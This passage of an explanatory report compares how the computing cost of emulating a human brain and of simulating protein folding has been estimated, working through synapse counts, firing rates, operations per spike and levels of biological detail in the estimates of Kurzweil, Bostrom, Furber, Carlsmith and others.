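# The computing cost of emulating a human brain and of folding proteins by simulation: how the estimates were made and how they have changed

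## What is being estimated, and in what units

The computing cost of a natural process is the amount of arithmetic a computer has to do to reproduce it. Researchers and forecasters have been estimating this cost for running a human brain on a computer since the 1980s, and for folding a protein by following the motion of its atoms since the late 1990s. The method is much the same in both cases. They count the parts, decide how often each part does something that matters, and estimate how much arithmetic each of those events requires. Counting the parts is easier than deciding what matters. Estimates for the same brain have differed by many factors of ten, mostly because the people making them disagreed about what matters or wanted the computer to reproduce different things.

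### Neurons and spikes

The brain does most of its fast signalling through neurons, cells that send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's axon, a thin fibre that branches many times, and each branch ends at a synapse, the junction with another neuron. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and many estimates of the brain's computing cost are essentially counts of these arrivals.

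The familiar figure of about 86 billion neurons in an adult human brain comes from a sample of four men's brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) analysed that sample and a later one from five women, and found that together they can only narrow the average to between 61 and 99 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group made the later count, has since defended the familiar figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The disagreement hardly matters for estimating the computing needed, because the range spans less than a factor of two and other inputs are far less certain. For example, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the number of synapses, and most short accounts quote the low end. The largest brain with a complete wiring map is a fruit fly's, which has 139,000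 neurons and 50 million connections according to Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved*.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, base their case that a computer could emulate a brain on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a simple idealised computer can compute anything that a physical system can compute. If a brain's activity is a computation in that sense, then some program can carry it out. They add that the program might be too slow to be useful, which is why the computing cost matters. They also suppose that the builders would need a full record of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next, but would not need to understand how the brain thinks. The hope is that emulating a brain would be like emulating an old games console, which a programmer can do without knowing how to play any of the games.

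### Chains that fold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. Most proteins work only after the chain has folded into a particular three-dimensional shape. Christian Anfinsen and his collaborators unfolded proteins in a test tube and found that they folded again without help from the cell, which meant that the order of the amino acids was enough to determine the shape. Biologists have since found several exceptions to this rule but still treat it as a sound working hypothesis (Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano, *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, 2025).

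The time a protein takes to fold matters a great deal here, because a simulation has to cover all of it. Most of the laboratory evidence concerns chains of roughly 20 to 300 amino acids that fold as a single unit. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, report that the small ones need a fraction of a microsecond per amino acid, while the slowest take about ten minutes in all under natural conditions. Microseconds to seconds covers the usual cases. Kraljević, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Reliability of Protein Folding Rate Predictions*, fitted a simple formula to 52 measured values:

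ln(k) = 30.788 − 5.985 × ln(L)

where L is the number of amino acids and k is the folding rate, meaning one divided by the folding time. With time in seconds, a chain of 100 amino acids comes out at about 40 milliseconds. The typical error of the fit is a factor of about sixteen in either direction, so the formula is good for a rough idea and not much more.

The computation needed to simulate a protein folding atom by atom depends on how long the protein takes to fold, not on how many shapes the chain could take. If each of 100 amino acids could sit in just two positions, the chain would have 2^100 possible shapes, and trying them all at a picosecond (10^-12 seconds) each would take something like ten billion years. This is Levinthal's paradox, named after the biologist Cyrus Levinthal. Real proteins plainly do not search this way, and a program that follows the atoms does not have to either.

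### Operations, rates and totals

Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. According to Carlsmith, in 2020 a V100 graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could do up to about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, did about 4 × 10^17.

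What counts as a FLOP varies somewhat. Operations on 16-bit numbers are less precise than operations on 64-bit numbers and take less hardware, so a machine's rating depends on which kind its makers had in mind. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used a looser unit, calculations per second (cps), which doesn't specify the kind of arithmetic. One can treat cps as roughly equal to FLOP/s, because the imprecision in these units is small compared with the disagreements in this field, which people measure in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

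A brain runs continuously, so its computing requirement is naturally expressed as a rate in FLOP/s, the number of operations needed for each second of its life. Protein folding ends, for the modeller's purposes, when the protein reaches its final shape, so its requirement is a total, the number of FLOP needed to get there from the loose chain. A total is a rate times a duration. If a brain needed 10^15 FLOP/s, a day of its life would take about 9 × 10^19 FLOP. A machine that could manage only 10^13 FLOP/s might still run it, given enough memory, but each second of brain time would take 100 seconds of computing, a real-time factor of 100.

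Forecasters liked the rate because they could compare it with the rates of actual computers. They could extend the trend in hardware until it reached the brain's rate, and so arrive at a date. The roboticist Hans Moravec and Kurzweil both argued along these lines. Both accepted that a fast enough machine would also need the right software, and offered further arguments about where the software would come from. Carlsmith points out that machine learning adds to the difficulty, because someone must first train the system, which means running it a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, trained on about five million games. Carlsmith's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a figure for the brain partly to help estimate training cost.

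Sandberg and Bostrom had other reasons for asking. They thought a working copy of a brain would be a test bed for neuroscience, and that brains anyone could duplicate would have enormous economic effects. They also saw an advantage in having a well-defined goal, whereas nobody in 2008 had a clear measure of how far off artificial intelligence was. Researchers wanted to simulate protein folding because a protein's shape governs its function and is slow to find by experiment. By Balasco and colleagues' count, several thousand specialists took nearly sixty years to determine about 200,000 structures.

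### Copying the process or matching the result

People who ask how much computing it takes to "run a brain" may mean either of two things. One is brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal chain of cause and effect at some chosen level of detail. The other is functional replication, doing the same task as the brain, or as one region of it, by any method that works. An emulation of the visual system would have counterparts of its cells. A program that recognises faces as well as a person does would functionally replicate one thing the visual system does, even if nothing inside it resembled a neuron.

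Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "simulation" for a model that matches outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes, such as a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. Most neuroscientists and chemists use "simulation" more widely, for any program that steps a model of something through time. The rest of this report uses that wider sense, in which a simulation of a billion neurons may or may not be an emulation of a particular person's brain.

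The estimate depends on whether the goal is to emulate the brain or to perform the same tasks. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed for emulation, and their figures ran from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s depending on how much biological detail the model had to include. Carlsmith estimated how much would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and put the chance that the tasks require more than 10^21 at under 10%. His figures are for a sufficient amount of computation, not the minimum. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is an old one. A builder could count the old bridge's bricks, or work out how many bricks would replace its steel, to find a number that is sufficient, but a better design might use far fewer.

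Protein folding has a similar split. Balasco and colleagues follow an older division of the problem into three parts: which forces make the final shape the stable one, by what route and how fast the chain reaches it, and how to work out the shape from the sequence. A folding simulation is meant to reproduce the route, and if it succeeds it also gives the shape. Structure prediction is meant to find only the shape, and the program may reach it by steps that no physical molecule would take. Balasco and colleagues judge that AlphaFold, DeepMind's learned predictor, and its relatives have come close to solving only the third part.

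### The arithmetic behind the estimates

Most of the estimates that start from a system's parts have the same form:

cost per simulated second = number of parts × events per part per second × operations per event

An imaginary animal has 1,000 neurons, each sending signals through 100 synapses and firing twice a second. It has 100,000 synapses, so there are 200,000 spike arrivals each second. If computing the effect of one arrival takes 10 FLOP, running the emulation takes 2 million FLOP/s, which any modern computer can easily manage.

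The estimate depends on what counts as an event. Many simulators update every synapse at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not there has been a spike. If each update counts as an event, each of the animal's synapses has 10,000 events a second instead of two, and the estimate for the same animal rises 5,000-fold, to 10 billion FLOP/s.

The number of operations per event depends just as much on modelling choices. For the simplest common model of a spiking neuron, Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond. For a model that tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, they give anything from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Errors in the three factors multiply, so if each could be wrong by a factor of ten, the product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. The estimate also depends on which processes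 the formula includes. Carlsmith adds separate terms for learning and for the brain's other, mostly slower, kinds of signalling, and he has to argue that these do not far exceed the rest. The formula leaves out memory and the traffic between chips, although Zanichelli and colleagues consider them the main hardware obstacle to simulating a mammal's brain today.

The protein estimate uses the same multiplication. The standard method, molecular dynamics, computes the forces on every atom and then moves the atoms a tiny step forward in time. So the parts are atoms, the events are time steps, and the operations are the arithmetic of the forces. Their product is a rate, and multiplying it by the folding time gives the total number of operations. The total is large mainly because the time step has to be about a femtosecond, or 10^-15 seconds. A protein that folds in 40 milliseconds therefore needs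 4 × 10^13 steps, and that number must still be multiplied by the number of atoms and the operations per atom in each step.

### What a fall in cost can mean

Reports that brain simulation or protein folding has become cheaper can refer to three different changes.

Programmers have sometimes found ways to do the same job with fewer operations. Updating the imaginary animal only when a spike arrives, instead of at fixed intervals, is a saving of this sort, provided the two programs give the same results. For real brain models, Zanichelli and colleagues expect the switch to save a couple of orders of magnitude or somewhat more. They warn that the gain shrinks in dense networks with many spikes, where tracking the events becomes a burden in itself, and that some detailed neuron models are hard to adapt because they change continuously.

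A job can also become cheaper or faster because each FLOP takes less money or time, even though the job needs as many FLOP as before. The largest machines show the scale of progress in hardware. Japan's Earth Simulator did 41 trillion FLOP/s in 2004, and the American supercomputer El Capitan does about 1.7 × 10^18, some 42,000 times as many. This comparison is only a rough guide to price, since the machines' budgets also differed. Better chips don't change how much arithmetic a brain or a protein requires.

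Finally, an easier task may have replaced the original one. The clearest case is predicting a protein's final shape instead of simulating its folding. The user gets the shape, perhaps with a tiny fraction of the FLOP, but doesn't learn how long the chain took to fold or which part folded first. That suits someone who only wanted the shape, but simulating the folding still takes as much computation as before.

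In brain emulation, it can be hard to tell whether a program uses a more efficient method or does an easier job. Suppose a modeller replaces detailed neurons, each with many compartments and its own branching shape, with simple ones that add up their inputs and fire. The new program needs far fewer operations, either because the detail made no difference to what the brain does or because the program leaves out part of the brain's work. Neuroscientists do not yet know which is true.

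## Counting neurons, synapses and spikes

Most people who have estimated the brain's computing requirement have multiplied parts, events and operations in the way just described, with synapses as the parts and arriving spikes as the events:

FLOP/s = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

A more careful estimate also counts the arithmetic needed to decide whether each neuron fires. A neuron combines the signals that have arrived at its synapses and then either produces a spike or stays quiet. Simulating this step adds enough arithmetic to matter, even though a brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron.

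Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found nine earlier estimates of the simple kind, made between 1989 and 2017, ranging from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. That range is fairly narrow compared with the 10^12 to 10^28 that *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, found across the whole literature. But the agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right because, as Carlsmith points out, the nine estimates share a method, and if it is wrong, they all are.

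### Three early counts

Ray Kurzweil's best-known count is in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took 10^11 neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and let every connection do 200 calculations a second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil used the same total, "20 million billion calculations per second", in Edge's *The Singularity*. The 200 is probably a maximum rate for each connection rather than a firing rate. When he restated the count in 2005, he started from a "reset time" of five milliseconds for each connection, which limits it to 200 actions a second. So he seems to have counted what the brain could do if every connection worked at its maximum rate, which is much more than it does.

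Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave each neuron 5,000 synapses and had signals cross them 100 times a second. He also multiplied by five, because he took each signal to contain about five bits of information:

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second. The last factor is questionable because a bit is a unit of information, and a computer can add a five-bit number in a single operation. Without that factor, the count is 5 × 10^16.

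Bostrom regarded his figure as close to an upper limit. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise, which suggested to him that the brain has a lot of redundancy and that a program might replace a group of 1,000 neurons with something that needs much less computation. He also considered whether his time steps, which were 10 milliseconds at a rate of 100 a second, were too long. He thought steps of one millisecond would be fine enough for nearly everything except a few special jobs, such as locating a sound with two ears. Steps that short would raise the answer tenfold, but he kept his original figure because his other inputs already seemed too high to him.

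The computer engineer Steve Furber made a similar calculation in *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (2004) to work out what machine could run a brain in real time. He assumed 10,000 inputs per neuron and a firing rate of "a few 10s of Hz" (Hz means times per second), and arrived at about 10^16 connections to handle per second. Those figures actually give a few times 10^16. The round number fits a rate of 10 spikes a second, which he uses later to calculate the traffic between processors. He allowed 10 computer instructions per connection, which he said was a guess, for a total of 10^17 instructions per second. He expected the job to take ten million processors of the kind he foresaw for the mid-2010s, at a cost of about $1 billion.

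Kurzweil, Bostrom and Furber all used 10^11 neurons, but their other inputs differ more than their totals suggest. Kurzweil had twice as many events per second as Furber, because he used a tenth as many synapses and a rate twenty times higher. Furber's total of 10^17 is still five times Kurzweil's, because he counted ten instructions per event where Kurzweil counted one operation. Bostrom's total is 12.5 times Kurzweil's, because he used five times as many synapses, half the rate and five operations per event.

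Some of the estimates have problems in their arithmetic. The chip designer Carver Mead wrote in 1990 that the brain has 10^16 synapses, that each receives a pulse about ten times a second, and that the brain therefore does 10^16 operations a second, but those figures multiply to 10^17. Robert Freitas's 1996 estimate, the lowest of the nine, assumed only 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, which at 10 spikes a second gives 10^14 bits per second. He then divided by 64, because supercomputers of the time handled 64-bit numbers, and got roughly 10^12 operations a second, whereas Bostrom multiplied by the number of bits in a signal.

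### How many synapses, and how often they are used

Synapses are hard to count because they begin to decay soon after death and are so small, at 200 to 500 billionths of a metre across, that anatomists need an electron microscope to see them. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found put the average at between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, in line with the total of 10^14 to 10^15 given earlier. Kurzweil's figure is at the bottom of this range and Furber's is at the top. If the range is right, a better count could change either man's answer by a factor of ten at most.

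The firing rate is much more uncertain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, so the old figures had some basis, but the formula requires an average over every neuron in the brain, including those that are silent. Recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Even these may be too high, because electrodes are more likely to pick up neurons that fire often. One estimate is that over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire too rarely for the usual methods to detect.

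The strongest evidence for a low average firing rate comes from the brain's energy use. Each spike lets ions flow through the cell's membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. In 2003 Peter Lennie used the energy available to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to estimate that it could support an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. He got 0.94 when he chose assumptions that all probably understated the energy needed for a spike. He calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

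Carlsmith gave most weight to this evidence and used 0.1 to 1 spike a second. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. The number of arrivals is proportional to the firing rate, so putting Carlsmith's rate into the other estimates, with nothing else changed, lowers them sharply. Kurzweil's count falls from 2 × 10^16 to between 10^13 and 10^14, Furber's to between 10^15 and 10^16, and Bostrom's unrounded total to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15.

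Experts who spoke to Carlsmith tended to use 1 to 10 spikes a second. He accepts that 10 is possible, though Lennie's estimate would then have to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

The saving also disappears if the program updates every synapse at fixed intervals, as with the imaginary animal. At one update per synapse per millisecond, emulating a human brain takes 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, however rarely its neurons fire. Carlsmith leaves out this extra computing because he considers the waste in present-day software an engineering problem that has nothing to do with how the brain performs its tasks.

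### What one spike costs

The lowest plausible estimate is one operation each time a spike arrives at a synapse. Neuroscientists often summarise a synapse by its weight, a number for how strongly a spike there pushes the receiving neuron towards or away from firing. When a spike arrives, the program adds the weight to the neuron's voltage, with no multiplication needed because a spike either happens or doesn't. The addition doesn't have to be precise. One study of synapse sizes found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, and some researchers think certain synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

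Carlsmith's high-end estimate is 100 operations per spike. The effect of a real spike is spread over some milliseconds as channels in the receiving cell open and then close, and the exact time course may influence when the cell fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations per spike to follow it. Carlsmith wasn't sure that this many were necessary, but he rounded up generously to leave room for things he might have missed.

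One candidate is the randomness of synapses. When a spike arrives, a synapse releases its chemical signal only some of the time, and at some synapses less than one time in ten. Drawing a random number for each arriving spike would take little computation, and most models leave out the randomness. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that it was an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways.

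Assuming 1 to 100 operations per spike, the count gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Two of those four orders of magnitude come from uncertainty about the number of operations per spike, one from the number of synapses and one from the firing rate.

AI Impacts avoided this question by looking at how existing supercomputers are built. It estimated the brain's communication at between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 "traversed edges per second", which in a brain means spikes crossing synapses. Computer scientists use the same unit to measure how fast a machine can follow links through a large network. Eight supercomputers traversed about 1.9 billion edges a second for every 10^12 FLOP/s of arithmetic, or one edge for about every 500 FLOP. If brains had the same balance, they would perform between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The ratio of 500 reflects how those machines were designed,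 with plenty of arithmetic relative to communication, rather than how many operations a spike needs. There is no particular reason to expect brains to have evolved the same balance, and AI Impacts had not looked into how similar the two ratios were likely to be.

### Deciding whether to fire

Deciding whether each neuron fires can take as much computation as processing spikes at synapses. One of the experts Carlsmith consulted expected the computation for firing decisions to be "in the noise", because synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. However, a simulated neuron usually has to check whether to fire at every time step. With a thousand or more steps a second and less than one spike a second, there are also 1,000 to 10,000 times as many steps as spikes, so the two factors roughly cancel.

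How large depends on the model of the neuron. Carlsmith worked out the cost for 10^11 neurons using several:

- The simplest is the unit used in artificial neural networks, which adds up its inputs and passes on the sum if it is above zero. At one operation every 10 milliseconds, a brain's worth of these needs 10^13 FLOP/s.
- Eugene Izhikevich designed a pair of equations that reproduces many of the firing patterns seen in real neurons, such as bursts or a gradual slowing, for 13 operations per millisecond. That makes about 10^15 FLOP/s.
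- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, follows the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. It takes about 120 operations for each tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

Carlsmith took the first and last as his limits, so the range for firing decisions is the same as for synapses, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He considered the Izhikevich model a decent default and thought running a Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron was probably overkill. Simpler models have predicted the spikes of some real neurons quite well. However, many of those tests used cells in a dish or injected current straight into the cell body, bypassing the branches where most synapses are.

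The total might be lower if a program didn't have to decide at every step whether a neuron fires. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, suggested that the program could collect a neuron's inputs over some period and then compute all the output spikes for that period at once. The total might be much higher if the branches of a neuron do complicated processing of their own, which Carlsmith regarded as the largest uncertainty about how much computation firing requires.

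### Learning and the overall figure

A brain also changes as it works, so a program that does everything a brain can do needs computation for those changes too. In the simplest models of learning, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity on either side of it, and each update takes perhaps three to five operations. Gradient descent, the method engineers use to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run one, because the program has to go back through the network to work out how each weight should change. Several of the neuroscientists Carlsmith asked favoured a figure of about this size for learning in the brain.

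Carlsmith had two further reasons for expecting learning not to add too much computation. First, much of learning is slow. Over two weeks, for instance, adult mice lose and regrow only 3 to 5% of the small spines that carry synapses, so even a very large calculation for each new spine would add little per second. Second, according to Lennie, more than half of the cortex's energy goes on ordinary signalling, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. If computation roughly follows energy use, learning should less than double the total. Carlsmith calls this energy argument very naive. The first argument is also uncertain, because a process that rarely changes a synapse may still need frequent calculation to decide when to change it, and there is no agreed model of how the brain learns.

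He added up the terms, judged that the brain's remaining kinds of signalling would not need a comparable amount of computation, and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s a plausible range for matching the brain's performance. His best guess for a model of this type was around 10^15. That figure follows from 10^15 synapses each receiving one spike a second, with one operation per spike, or from the Izhikevich model alone. He relied mainly on this count in judging that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough.

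Carlsmith's conclusion depends a good deal on judgement. He is a philosopher by training and relied heavily on conversations with more than 30 experts, some of whom thought his range too low. He warns that the people who agreed to talk may have leaned towards lower numbers. The experts' views also depended heavily on where they put the burden of proof. Some started from a simple model that had worked and wanted evidence before adding detail, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence before leaving anything out. There was so little data that either group could keep its original view.

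### From a mouse neuron to a human brain

A more recent count starts with the computing and memory needed to simulate one neuron and its synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron for a mouse. They considered two designs. The one that needs less computing treats each cell as a point neuron, which ignores the cell's shape and just sums its inputs and fires. The other gives each cell five compartments with their own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and its synapses can become briefly stronger or weaker with use. Neither design includes long-term learning, so the emulation could not form new memories.

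For the 70 million neurons of a mouse this comes to between 2 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and to one or two terabytes of memory. Multiplying by 86 billion instead gives a first figure for a human brain:

86 × 10^9 × (0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s) ≈ 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

86 × 10^9 × (15 to 30 kilobytes) ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

The computing estimate runs from below the top of Carlsmith's range to above it. His best guess is equivalent to only 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The two don't conflict, because this estimate is for emulating the brain's cells, while his is for performing its tasks.

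Emulating a human neuron may well take more computation than emulating a mouse neuron. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a later web summary of their work, give the mouse brain a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres and about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, or some 3,000 synapses per neuron. They list the human number as still to be determined, but their figures for brain volume imply that each human neuron has two to three times as much space. If synapses were packed as densely as in the mouse, a human neuron would have roughly 6,000 to 9,000 of them. That is probably too many, because a larger share of the human brain is long-distance wiring with few synapses. The older range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses for the whole brain gives about 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. Human neurons might also fire at a different average rate, or need more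 than five compartments to represent their branches.

The 2025 work contains a bigger discrepancy. The web summary gives 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a mouse brain and about 10^19 for a human brain, which is 30 to 400 times more than the per-neuron figures imply. Differences between the species can't explain this, because both totals come to roughly 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron. The likely reason is how the programs treat synapses between spikes. A program that updates 3,000 synapses 10,000 times a second, at three or four operations each, needs about 10^8 FLOP/s for every neuron. One that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives needs far less, even if it still updates the neurons at fixed time steps. So the scaled-up figure of 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s probably holds only for the second kind of program, which few neuroscientists use so far.

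The two memory figures agree with each other and with the early counts, at one to three petabytes for a human brain. Furber allowed one byte for each of 10^15 synapses, which is one petabyte, and Bostrom also thought one byte per synapse was reasonable. Memory estimates have varied less than computing estimates because the program has to store every synapse whether or not it is active, so the memory needed doesn't depend on the firing rate.

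This has shifted the bottleneck from speed towards memory. Bostrom expected speed to be the limit, because computers had about one byte of memory for every operation per second, while a synapse that received 100 signals a second needed far more operations than bytes. Lower estimates of firing rates have since removed most of that imbalance, and computers now have much less memory relative to their speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004, about a quarter of a byte per FLOP/s. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes, about 0.003 bytes per FLOP/s. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the state of a human brain at 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron would take about 4,500 to 9,000 chips. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons allows up to 100 kilobytes per neuron and suggests 20,000 chips, which he expects would spend most of their time moving data.

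The counts compare as follows, with Kurzweil's calculations and Furber's instructions treated as FLOP.

| Author | Year | Inputs | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1998 | 10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits | 2.5 × 10^17, rounded to 10^17 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Furber | 2004 | 10^11 neurons × 10,000 inputs × about 10 spikes a second × 10 instructions | 10^17 |
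| Carlsmith, synapses | 2020 | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike a second × 1 to 100 FLOP | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, firing decisions | 2020 | 10^11 neurons × 100 to about 10^6 FLOP/s each | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, mouse neuron scaled up | 2025 | 8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s each | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, human-scale total | 2025 | 8.6 × 10^10 neurons, probably with every synapse updated at each time step | about 10^19 |

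## How biological detail raises the estimate, and the ceiling set by energy

The estimates so far treat a neuron as something that adds up its inputs and fires, or at most as five connected compartments. Real neurons have many kinds of ion channel in their branches, and chemical reactions inside the cell change its behaviour over periods from milliseconds to weeks. If some of this detail affects what the brain does, a model has to include it, which raises the computing requirement, possibly by a great deal.

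### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom worked out how much it might go up. At a workshop they held in Oxford in May 2007, one participant, John Fiala, proposed a list of levels at which someone could model a brain, and they adapted it into a scale of eleven. Level 1 is a program made of high-level parts, like classic AI, and level 11 includes quantum interactions between molecules. They estimated the computation for levels 3 to 10 with the usual multiplication. These are the figures as they published them:

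| Level | What the model follows | Things to update | FLOP each | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4, spiking network | Spikes of single neurons, state of each synapse | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5, electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each piece of a cell | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
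| 6, metabolome | Also the concentrations of about 100 small molecules | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7, proteome | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^21 states | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
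| 10 | Every molecule separately | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

The range people usually quote, 10^15 to 10^30, covers levels 3 to 9. Level 10 is a molecular dynamics simulation of the brain, in steps of one femtosecond.

Two of the totals are wrong. The inputs for level 4 multiply to 10^19, not 10^18, though AI Impacts repeats the lower figure. The level 5 total is about ten times too high because it counts 1,000 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond, when a Hodgkin–Huxley model needs roughly that many for a whole millisecond. An appendix has the opposite error. It treats a millisecond's computation as a full second's, which gives 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for much the same model. When corrected, the level 5 and appendix estimates both come to about 10^21 FLOP/s. The authors wanted only orders of magnitude and called the numbers "quite debatable", but the correction to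 level 5 matters in the comparison with the brain's energy.

Level 5 needs so many compartments because voltage varies along a neuron's branches. Modellers usually make compartments short enough that the voltage differs by only about 5% between neighbours, which can mean a hundredth of a millimetre or less where a neuron branches heavily. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed one compartment per synapse, or 10,000 per neuron. The time step has to be short because an ion channel can open in a tenth of a millisecond. Levels 4 and 5 need about the same amount of memory because the program stores a similar number of values at each, though it performs many more calculations on them at level 5.

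The estimates from level 6 on look too high. They allow 1,000 FLOP for each chemical in a compartment, 10,000 times a second, whereas earlier levels allowed 1,000 FLOP for all the compartment's electrical variables together. Sandberg and Bostrom say that gene activity changes over minutes to hours and might not need such short time steps. If a program could update the proteins of level 7 once a second, the total would fall from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP/s.

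Nobody knows which level of detail an emulation needs. In an informal poll at the workshop, most people chose levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two others thought the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 or 9. All of them assumed that detail below some level stops mattering, a property physicists call scale separation. A programmer can emulate a computer by tracking its bits, because small fluctuations in the underlying currents don't change them. Turbulent fluids lack this property, so predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones. The brain might have scale separation at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the chemistry. Experimenters have influenced an animal's decisions by stimulating a single neuron, which shows that a disturbance in one cell can grow but doesn't show whether a molecular one can.

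Some much higher estimates simply assume that very small parts do the brain's computing. Jack Tuszynski, for example, got 10^28 FLOP/s by treating the units of microtubules, tiny tubes that help give a cell its shape, as bits that switch about every nanosecond. His calculation gives the number of switches if the units do behave this way, but it is not evidence that thinking depends on the switching.

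Kurzweil also made a separate estimate for a detailed simulation. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he wrote that about 10^16 cps would be enough to match what the brain does, but that copying a particular person might mean simulating the nonlinearities of every connection, the ways in which a neuron's inputs do more than add up. He allowed 1,000 calculations each time a connection acts:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 a second × 10^3 calculations = 2 × 10^19

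He rounded the number of events to 10^16 a second, which gave 10^19 cps. The rate of 200 spikes a second is again a maximum. At 0.1 to 1 spike a second, the same calculation gives 10^16 to 10^17 cps, provided the branches don't have to be computed between spikes.

### How much one neuron computes

A neuron receives most of its inputs on its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. Many of the synapses there have NMDA receptors, channels that magnesium blocks while the voltage is low. If nearby inputs have already raised the voltage, the block lifts and more current flows in, which raises the voltage further. A group of inputs arriving together on one branch can therefore set off a local surge called an NMDA spike, whereas the same inputs scattered over the cell would not. Spikes in dendrites seem to be common. Carlsmith cites one set of recordings from living animals in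 which dendrites produced five times as many spikes as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as many during exploration.

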